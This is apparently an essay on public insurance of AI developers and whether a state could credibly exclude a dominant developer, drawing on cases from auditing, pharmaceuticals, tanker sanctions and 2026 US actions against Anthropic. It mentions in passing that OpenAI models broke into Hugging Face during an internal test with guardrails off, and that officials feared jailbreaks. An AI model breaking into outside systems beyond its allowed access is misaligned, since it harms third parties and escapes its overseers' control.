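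This uncertainty weakens deterrence as well as compensation. If a developer that skipped the safeguard had only a 50% chance of being held liable, it would expect to pay half as much, just as it would if half of all breaches went undetected.

The Hugging Face attack happened during an internal test, so public cover for "released models" would not have applied. The guardrails were off on purpose, to measure what the models could do without them. A rule that safeguards must always be on would make every such test a breach, and developers might stop running tests that the state wants. The contract should instead require the developer to isolate the test.

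OpenAI's standard terms limit what it owes a business customer to the fees paid in the previous 12 months. If a hospital had paid $2m in that time and lost $100m because of a faulty model, it could usually claim only $2m, and public cover for the developer's liability would pay no more. The contract does not bind the hospital's patients, but they would probably have to prove that somebody was negligent.

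A bill in Ohio would make victims' claims harder. Courts would presume that a developer endorsed by an approved verifier was not liable for the harms the verifier had assessed. Victims could defeat the presumption only with clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct, a material misrepresentation to the verifier or the concealment of a risk. Victims could therefore lose compensation because a developer had complied, whereas the danger in motor and nuclear law was that they would lose it because of a firm's breach.

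The FRONTIER Act bill would also protect the verifier. Victims of a catastrophe could sue it only for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct. A state that had paid the victims and taken over their claims would have the same difficulty recovering money from a careless verifier.

Trout and colleagues list one remedy, making developers strictly liable for certain catastrophic harms, as nuclear operators are in some countries. The state could still consider whether a developer was careless or breached the reinsurance conditions when deciding how much to reclaim from it.

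### The case against public cover

Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, two American scholars of insurance law, argued in May 2026 that worries about whether AI is insurable "will prove to be either exaggerated or unwarranted". According to CSIS, they argue that existing policies pay some AI claims and that a specialised market will grow, as it did for cyberattacks. Insurers excluded cyberattacks from general policies and later sold separate cover for them.

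Recent events partly support the view that private insurers can cover AI losses. Several insurers started offering explicit AI cover in 2025 and 2026 without government help. Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026) reports that in November the insurer Cowbell announced a separate policy for American businesses whose AI agents act on their behalf. But that policy is for smaller firms that use AI, and the explicit cover now on sale still has low limits. Private insurers may well manage most everyday losses, but probably not a $60bn loss from one developer's model.

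Investors could supply more money through catastrophe bonds, which AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) recommends partly to make developers adopt stricter safety standards. Trout and colleagues are doubtful because such bonds provide only about 0.5% of cover in the cyber market, and investors would still need an expensive assessment of a risk that the developer understands much better than they do.

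CSIS answers Abraham and Sharkey by saying that a backstop would cost nothing if private insurance proved adequate. That answer is too optimistic, because moral hazard can raise the risk of disaster even in years when the state pays nothing.

Other sceptics doubt that insurers will enforce safety conditions. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff studied cyber insurance and concluded that insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, asked shallow questions about security and enforced their requirements inconsistently. A public reinsurer that relied on private insurers to police AI developers could have the same problem. By contrast, AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues that compulsory insurance would work better than verifiers whom developers hire, because an insurer loses its own money when it misjudges a risk.

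A private insurer's reason to check the safeguard depends on how much of the loss it bears. In the layered example, it pays only $500m of the $60bn, less than 1%, so it has some reason to check but much less than the state does. Like British motor insurers before 2019, it might also look for breaches only after a disaster. If the state paid victims despite a breach and let the insurer keep its $500m, it would reward the insurer for failing to check earlier.

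## 2025 and 2026: whether a state could exclude a dominant AI developer

If a public reinsurer's own checks showed that a developer had switched off a safeguard, the reinsurer would still have to act on the finding. Its heaviest sanction is exclusion, which withdraws the developer's access to public cover. Economists have a reason to doubt that a state would exclude a company that hospitals, banks and ministries depend on. In 2026, however, the United States twice cut off a leading AI developer, though neither time for breaking a condition of insurance.

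### Why a developer might not believe the threat

Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott described the general problem in 1977, in *Rules Rather than Discretion*. In one of their examples, a government wants nobody to live on a flood plain, so it announces that it will not build dams to protect anyone who does. This is good policy until enough people have built houses there, at which point the government will prefer building the dams to letting the houses flood. People know this, so they build, and the government gives in.

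Exclusion has the same weakness. In the running example, dropping the safeguard adds $300m a year to the expected harm. Suppose shutting the developer out would cost its customers $10bn in lost services. Before the breach, the threat costs the state nothing and may persuade the developer to keep the safeguard. After the breach, carrying out the threat would cost $10bn to prevent $300m a year in expected harm, so it would take about 33 years for the benefits to cover the cost, and the developer can work this out too.

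The state might also consider the effect on other developers. If excluding one developer stopped four others from dropping the same safeguard, the benefit would be $1.5bn a year and the state would recover the $10bn in less than seven years. But officials would have to accept a certain and visible loss to prevent disasters, a benefit that would be hard to see and might come under a later government.

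The threat of exclusion can deter a developer even if the state is unlikely to carry it out, because the penalty is so heavy. If exclusion would cost the developer's owners $40bn, a 0.75% yearly chance of it is an expected loss of $300m a year, equal to the harm the safeguard prevents. This deterrence is fragile. Trout describes the founders of technology start-ups as unusually optimistic and tolerant of risk, and such founders may treat a chance below 1% as zero.

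### When a developer can expect a rescue

In the 2025 article on regulation by insurance, Trout uses the term "charity hazard" for the carelessness that comes from expecting the government to help after a disaster. For it to arise among leading AI developers, Trout writes, a disaster must be large enough to force an emergency response, and the industry must seem so important to the economy or national security that the government would feel obliged to prop it up.

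Trout considers the first condition met until someone can rule out disasters such as an AI-assisted biological attack or the failure of critical infrastructure. The second looks more likely to hold over time, because American administrations of both parties increasingly treat the industry as vital.

Besides bailing out a bankrupt company, a government might rescue a developer by sending its own teams to contain the damage, paying relief to victims, or giving the developer cheap loans and contracts while it recovers. Each of these moves costs from the developer to the public. Trout's brief look at the 2010 *Deepwater Horizon* oil spill suggests that such help was quite limited in that case, although the companies responsible relied on the government's emergency services before any repayment.

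A disaster can also turn the government against an industry. After the Fukushima accident, Japan shut down nearly all its reactors for several years. Trout argues that rescue and backlash are to some extent mutually exclusive, so anyone who expects a backlash should worry less about charity hazard. But a government could do both, by keeping a developer's models running and paying its victims while punishing its owners. A backlash also comes only after people have been hurt, and it affects careful developers as well as the careless one. If an inspector finds a disabled safeguard before anyone is hurt, there is no public anger to help officials exclude the developer.

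### Auditors, drug companies, banks and Boeing

In March 2002 the US Justice Department indicted Arthur Andersen, one of the five accounting firms that audited most large American companies, over the shredding of documents about its client Enron. Clients began to leave before the trial. A jury convicted the firm in June, and it stopped auditing public companies at the end of August. The Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction three years later, when little of the firm remained.

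The government was willing to act against Andersen, and the remaining four firms absorbed its clients. But the penalty was irreversible, and it weakened the threat against the next firm. In 2005 KPMG, one of the four, admitted to selling illegal tax shelters. Prosecutors let it pay $456m under an agreement that postponed, and eventually ended, the criminal case. A conviction might have left large companies with only three auditors to choose from.

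In the US, a company convicted of certain health-care crimes must be excluded from Medicare and Medicaid, the federal programmes that pay for much of the country's medicine. In 2009 Pfizer agreed to pay $2.3bn over the illegal marketing of several drugs, including the painkiller Bextra. A subsidiary, Pharmacia & Upjohn Company, Inc., pleaded guilty and was excluded, while Pfizer went on selling to both programmes. CNN reported in 2010 that the subsidiary was a shell that had never sold a pill. One of the prosecutors told the network that excluding Pfizer would have hurt employees who had done nothing wrong.

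The same thing could happen in AI if a developer assigned its licence, or its guilty plea, to an empty subsidiary. An exclusion statute would have to apply to the whole corporate group and to any company that takes over its models.

In May 2015 four large banks pleaded guilty to conspiring to manipulate currency prices, and a fifth, UBS, pleaded guilty over an interest-rate benchmark. Under American securities law, a company with such a conviction automatically loses certain privileges, including a faster way to sell its securities. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) immediately waived those penalties for the banks. Commissioner Kara Stein dissented, counting at least 23 waivers of one type for the same five banks in nine years.

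In 2024 Boeing agreed to plead guilty to fraud in connection with the 737 MAX, after two crashes that killed 346 people. A conviction could have put its defence contracts at risk unless the Pentagon granted a waiver. A judge rejected the plea deal, and in 2025 the government dropped the case in return for payments and safety spending, so Boeing never needed the waiver.

The US government has carried out narrower exclusions. From 2003 to 2005 the Air Force suspended three of Boeing's space units, which had obtained confidential documents belonging to a competitor, Lockheed Martin. It also moved rocket launches worth about $1bn to Lockheed Martin, but kept buying Boeing's aircraft. In November 2012 the Environmental Protection Agency barred BP from new federal contracts because of its conduct in the *Deepwater Horizon* disaster. Existing contracts continued, and the ban ended in March 2014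 when BP accepted outside monitoring.

These firms were punished for crimes or misconduct in contracting, and none had broken a condition of public insurance. The cases still suggest that officials avoid exclusions that would hurt a government's own suppliers or markets. When a conviction would have triggered one, officials altered the conviction or waived the exclusion. They were more willing to act when the sanction covered one line of business or only future contracts.

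### Tanker insurance for Iranian oil

Withdrawing insurance can be a powerful sanction. In 2012 the European Union tried to cut Iran's oil income. From July 1 it prohibited European companies from insuring ships that carried Iranian crude, wherever the oil was going. The shipping clubs that had defended pay-first clauses, together with similar clubs elsewhere, insured about 90% of the world's ocean-going tonnage and depended heavily on European reinsurance. Most shipowners therefore could not carry Iranian oil without losing their cover.

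Iran's crude exports fell from about 2.5m barrels a day in 2011 to about 1.5m in 2012. Insurance was only part of the cause. The EU had also stopped buying the oil, and the United States was threatening foreign banks that handled payments for it.

Importing countries replaced some of the cover. Japan's parliament authorised a state guarantee of up to $7.6bn for each tanker. Indian state insurers offered policies worth far less than the clubs' usual cover. South Korea stopped importing for about two months, then resumed using Iranian tankers with Iranian insurance.

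An AI developer excluded by one state might similarly find another willing to insure it, particularly one that wanted its models or staff. That state's cover could also be worse for victims. European clubs covered oil spills up to $1bn, as they had for the *Prestige*, so victims of a spill from a thinly insured tanker would have had far less to claim.

The EU could bear the cost of this exclusion because it had already given up the oil. A state that relied on a developer's models every day would be in Japan's position, since Japan needed the oil and paid to insure it.

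### The argument over a backstop for OpenAI

In November 2025 the US government had to say publicly whether it would support an AI developer financially. OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, said on November 5 that the company wanted banks, private equity and a federal "backstop" or "guarantee" to help finance its infrastructure, according to Newsio (2025). She later softened the remark. The proposal concerned loans for data centres, not compensation for victims.

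David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, replied the next day that there would be no federal bailout. He said the country had at least five major developers of frontier models and that if one failed, others would take its place. Officials told Bloomberg that the idea was not on the table (*Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar*, 2025).

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also rejected it, saying in Bloomberg's *Altman Says OpenAI Doesn’t Want a Government Bailout for AI* (2025) that taxpayers should not rescue companies that make bad decisions. But PC Gamer quoted him as saying that when something becomes "sufficiently huge", the federal government is in effect the insurer of last resort. Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to OpenAI that she feared it was laying the groundwork for government guarantees.

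The government gave up nothing by refusing, since no developer was failing and no service was about to stop. In Kydland and Prescott's example, the government also announced that it would build no dams. The journalist Shakeel Hashim, quoted in Semafor's *Why OpenAI won’t need a government bailout*, argued that if winning a race with China really is existential, public money seems the natural end point. His argument is a stronger form of Trout's second condition.

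By June 2026 the discussion had turned to ownership. According to Fortune (2026), Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed 50% government ownership of AI companies, and President Trump had hinted that he liked the idea of federal stakes. Sacks, who had left his post, opposed Sanders's bill. If a state owned half of a developer worth $300bn, and excluding the developer cut its value by a tenth, the state would lose $15bn. That potential loss would make the state a poor judge of whether to exclude the developer.

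### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The Pentagon excluded Anthropic's model Claude in 2026 over a contract term. Anthropic sold Claude for national security work but prohibited its use for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded on February 24 that the company accept all lawful uses by February 27, and it refused. On March 3 he formally found that Claude was a significant supply-chain risk. On March 6 the department ordered Claude's removal within 180 days.

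The government went beyond its own purchases. Hegseth designated the company under a second law and told military contractors to stop doing any business with it, and President Trump ordered a government-wide ban. On August 27 Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down the second designation and blocked both orders, finding that the administration had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its views (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). Her order still let the Pentagon choose another supplier (Popular AI, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, 2026).

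On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the first designation by two votes to one, under a 2018 procurement security law. The majority held that the law covers a company that alters how its product works, whatever its motives. It also accepted that the Secretary could break with the company completely instead of examining each use of Claude to find a milder remedy. Judge Henderson, dissenting, warned that the company's replacement would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same designation. CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, argued in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling increased uncertainty for contractors.

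The department found substitutes, but took longer than the 180 days, which would have ended on September 2. On September 11 it was still preparing to move its classified work off Anthropic by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). In early October BBC News Mundo's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026) reported that the department had stopped using Claude, which had analysed intelligence data through a system called Maven, and had switched to other models. Shyam Sankar, the technology chief of the defence contractor Palantir, said the change had no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Sankar works for a supplier that wants to keep the Pentagon's confidence, so the actual impact may have been greater.

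Anthropic says the designation cost it billions of dollars in lost business, but investors still valued it at $965bn in May. The rest of the government did not fully follow the Pentagon. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick suggested that the company and the President were "in tune", and a Pentagon official then had to confirm that the label still applied (FedScoop 2026, *Anthropic faces different government responses as Pentagon battle continues*; Curi 2026, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*). In September Anthropic extended to the end of October its deal offering Claude to federal agencies for $1 a user (Will 2026, *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month*).

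The case weakens the claim that a government would never exclude a developer whose model it uses in sensitive work. It gives less support to the idea that governments would do so for the sake of safety, because Anthropic lost the Pentagon's business for keeping restrictions on its model. A public reinsurer might require a developer to keep restrictions of that kind, so complying with one agency's terms could breach another's. The statute that creates the cover would have to specify which requirement prevails.

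### Eighteen days without Fable 5

The second American action affected far more people. On June 12, 2026, the government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order also covered the company's own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company had to disable both models for every customer to ensure compliance. Its other models stayed available.

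The government feared that hostile users could jailbreak the models, or get around their safeguards. According to Baran (2026), in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, executives at Amazon and reviewers at the National Security Agency had raised the concern. Anthropic replied that it had seen only one technique, which exposed minor software flaws that other public models could also find. It said that applying the same standard to every developer would essentially stop new releases.

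On June 26 officials let more than 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos 5 again, and on June 30 they withdrew the controls altogether. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on future releases. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, adds that the company would let federal authorities test frontier models before release. The Commerce Department reserved the right to restore the controls if Anthropic did not keep its commitments.

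The government was therefore willing to act within hours against a product with hundreds of millions of users, but unwilling or unable to keep the restriction for three weeks. More than 100 cybersecurity researchers objected that the ban was hampering defensive work. The company also had reason to settle because it was preparing to sell shares to the public. It is unclear whether pressure on the government or on the company ended the dispute, but the government obtained commitments that a longer ban might not have improved.

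The order rested on export law, and Anthropic had no insurance condition to breach. The episode still resembles a ladder step that stops new models and leaves older ones running, and it shows that timing matters. Around the same time, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models lifted by US Commerce Department*. Because OpenAI held the model back before its wider release, customers did not lose something they had already built into their work. Altman objected to the government "picking the customers", a separate problem because officials could favour some businesses over their competitors.

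### Compulsory and voluntary cover

The effect of exclusion depends on whether the developer needs the cover to operate. If the law prohibits releasing a model without public cover, exclusion amounts to a ban. Trout's 2024 plan works partly this way, since a developer that has not taken part in the last risk survey may not train a new frontier model. A motorist who cannot get insurance must also stop driving, but hospitals do not depend on that motorist as they may on a dominant AI developer.

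If cover is voluntary, the excluded developer simply carries on without it, and the victims of the $60bn disaster would again go $20bn short.

Losing voluntary cover may not punish the developer. An uninsured developer with $40bn in assets can lose at most $40bn, while a fair premium reflects the full $60bn loss.

| Safeguard | Fair yearly premium for full cover | Expected yearly loss without cover |
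|---|---|---|
| On | $300m | $200m |
| Off | $600m | $400m |

A developer that switched off the safeguard and lost its cover would save $200m a year compared with paying the proper premium. Exclusion would hurt it only if the state had been selling cover too cheaply, or if customers, lenders or investors insisted on insurance. Some probably would insist, but a developer with a popular model might persuade them to accept the risk.

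The state can easily exclude a developer from voluntary cover, because doing so reduces the state's own exposure and interrupts no service. The threat of exclusion is therefore believable, but it has little effect. Under compulsory cover the threat would have a large effect, because an excluded developer would have to stop operating, and for the same reason the state would be reluctant to carry it out. A government might let an excluded developer operate "temporarily" without cover, but the public would then still be exposed to the dangerous model and would no longer have the insurance.

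### Exclusions a state might carry out

A hold on new models is the most promising form of exclusion because existing customers would keep what they have while the developer's most valuable new product was delayed. If a new model would bring in $10bn a year, a 90-day hold would cost the developer about $2.5bn, so a 12% yearly chance of a hold would be enough to outweigh the $300m of expected harm from dropping the safeguard. BP's suspension from new contracts lasted about 16 months, so a government can sustain this type of sanction when current supplies continue.

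However, a hold on release does not stop the developer from using the new model internally, and OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during an internal test. The condition would also have to limit internal use, at least for tasks that give a model access to outside systems. A long hold would eventually hurt customers, because old models become less useful as competitors improve theirs.

Another design would make shareholders pay the fine instead of the business. In 1981 the legal scholar John Coffee proposed that companies pay fines in newly issued shares. If a developer worth $300bn issued shares worth $300m to a victims' fund, existing owners would lose about 0.1% of the company. The company would keep its cash, staff and safeguards, and officials could not argue that the fine would put a hospital's supplier out of business.

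The state should not keep those shares, because their value would depend on the company's success, which would give the state the same conflict of interest that federal ownership would create. An independent trustee could sell them over a fixed period. Valuing a private developer would also cause a dispute, and large penalties could drive away employees paid in shares.

Automatic triggers address the commitment problem by taking the decision away from officials once a breach has happened. Officials got around such triggers in the Pfizer and bank cases, where prosecutors chose which company would plead guilty and the SEC waived the consequences. A trigger that depends on a conviction leaves the decision to whoever negotiates the plea. For AI developers, the trigger should be a fact that a log or an outside evaluator can establish, such as a required safeguard being off for more than seven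 days.

An automatic sanction has to be small enough for the legislature to tolerate. An automatic ban on every model would probably last only until the first emergency vote. An automatic 90-day hold, with the written reasons and short-lived exceptions that bank law requires, would be easier to leave in place. It would also do less damage if the evaluator made a mistake. Arthur Andersen won its appeal three years too late, but a developer could recover from a hold that a court ended after a few weeks.

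Independence also helps when the body making the decision has other interests at stake. In the Pentagon dispute, the department that decided to exclude Anthropic was also the customer whose terms the company had refused. In June, the Commerce Secretary announced the terms on which his own department lifted the controls. Governments partly solved the problem that Kydland and Prescott identified in monetary policy by giving central banks control of interest rates. A similar body for AI cover would not buy models, promote the industry or own shares in it. Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent statutory process with a technical basis.

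Congress could still overrule an independent body or cut its budget, and a president might pressure its members. The body would also need evaluators from a small profession in which the developers are major employers. But independence makes sparing a developer slower and more public, which may be enough to change what the developer expects.

The industry could apply some of the pressure itself. After Three Mile Island, American reactor owners formed an organization to inspect one another's plants, and membership became a condition of coverage from their mutual insurer. Trout cites a case in which the organization got a plant owner's chief executive and chief operating officer dismissed by passing damaging information to the regulator. Removing the executives who approved a breach would not interrupt service. But an AI mutual with only five competing members might use the same power against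 a rival, so the public body should make the final decision.

### Dependence on about five developers

All these designs may fail if a country depends on a few developers. Suppose five developers each serve a fifth of the market. If the state excludes one, the other four need 25% more computing capacity to take on its customers. If it then excludes a second, the remaining three must each serve a third of the market, 67% more than at the start. Each exclusion makes the next one harder, a problem prosecutors also faced when they dealt with KPMG after Andersen's collapse.

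The developers might also breach the same condition at the same time. If competition led all five to skip an evaluation, the state could not exclude them all, and each would be less likely to be excluded because the others had skipped it too. Anyone who believes the country is in a race with China would also resist a hold on new models, since those are the models that matter for the race. On this view, officials would eventually give in even with a narrower sanction.

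The best reply is that the five are partly interchangeable, as Sacks argued when he ruled out a bailout. The Pentagon replaced a model in classified work in about seven months, but it is one customer and had large contractors to manage the change. A small hospital might take longer or fail. A 90-day hold, however, requires nobody to switch. It leaves the market with five suppliers and lets competitors close part of the offender's lead.

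Simultaneous breaches are harder to deal with. The state could stagger the holds so that at least three developers could always release new models, or fine all five developers in shares, since issuing shares uses no computing capacity. Neither would work if the government would not accept a delay to any developer. In that case it should not sell cover that relies on exclusion, and would have to depend on premiums, security collected in advance and recourse after a loss.

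A state can also reduce its dependence before it needs to make a threat. It could require its own departments and operators of essential services to keep a second developer's model tested and ready. The Pentagon began looking for a replacement after the dispute started, and needed more than the 180 days it had allowed itself. A second supplier would cost money every year, and smaller organisations would need help to pay for it.
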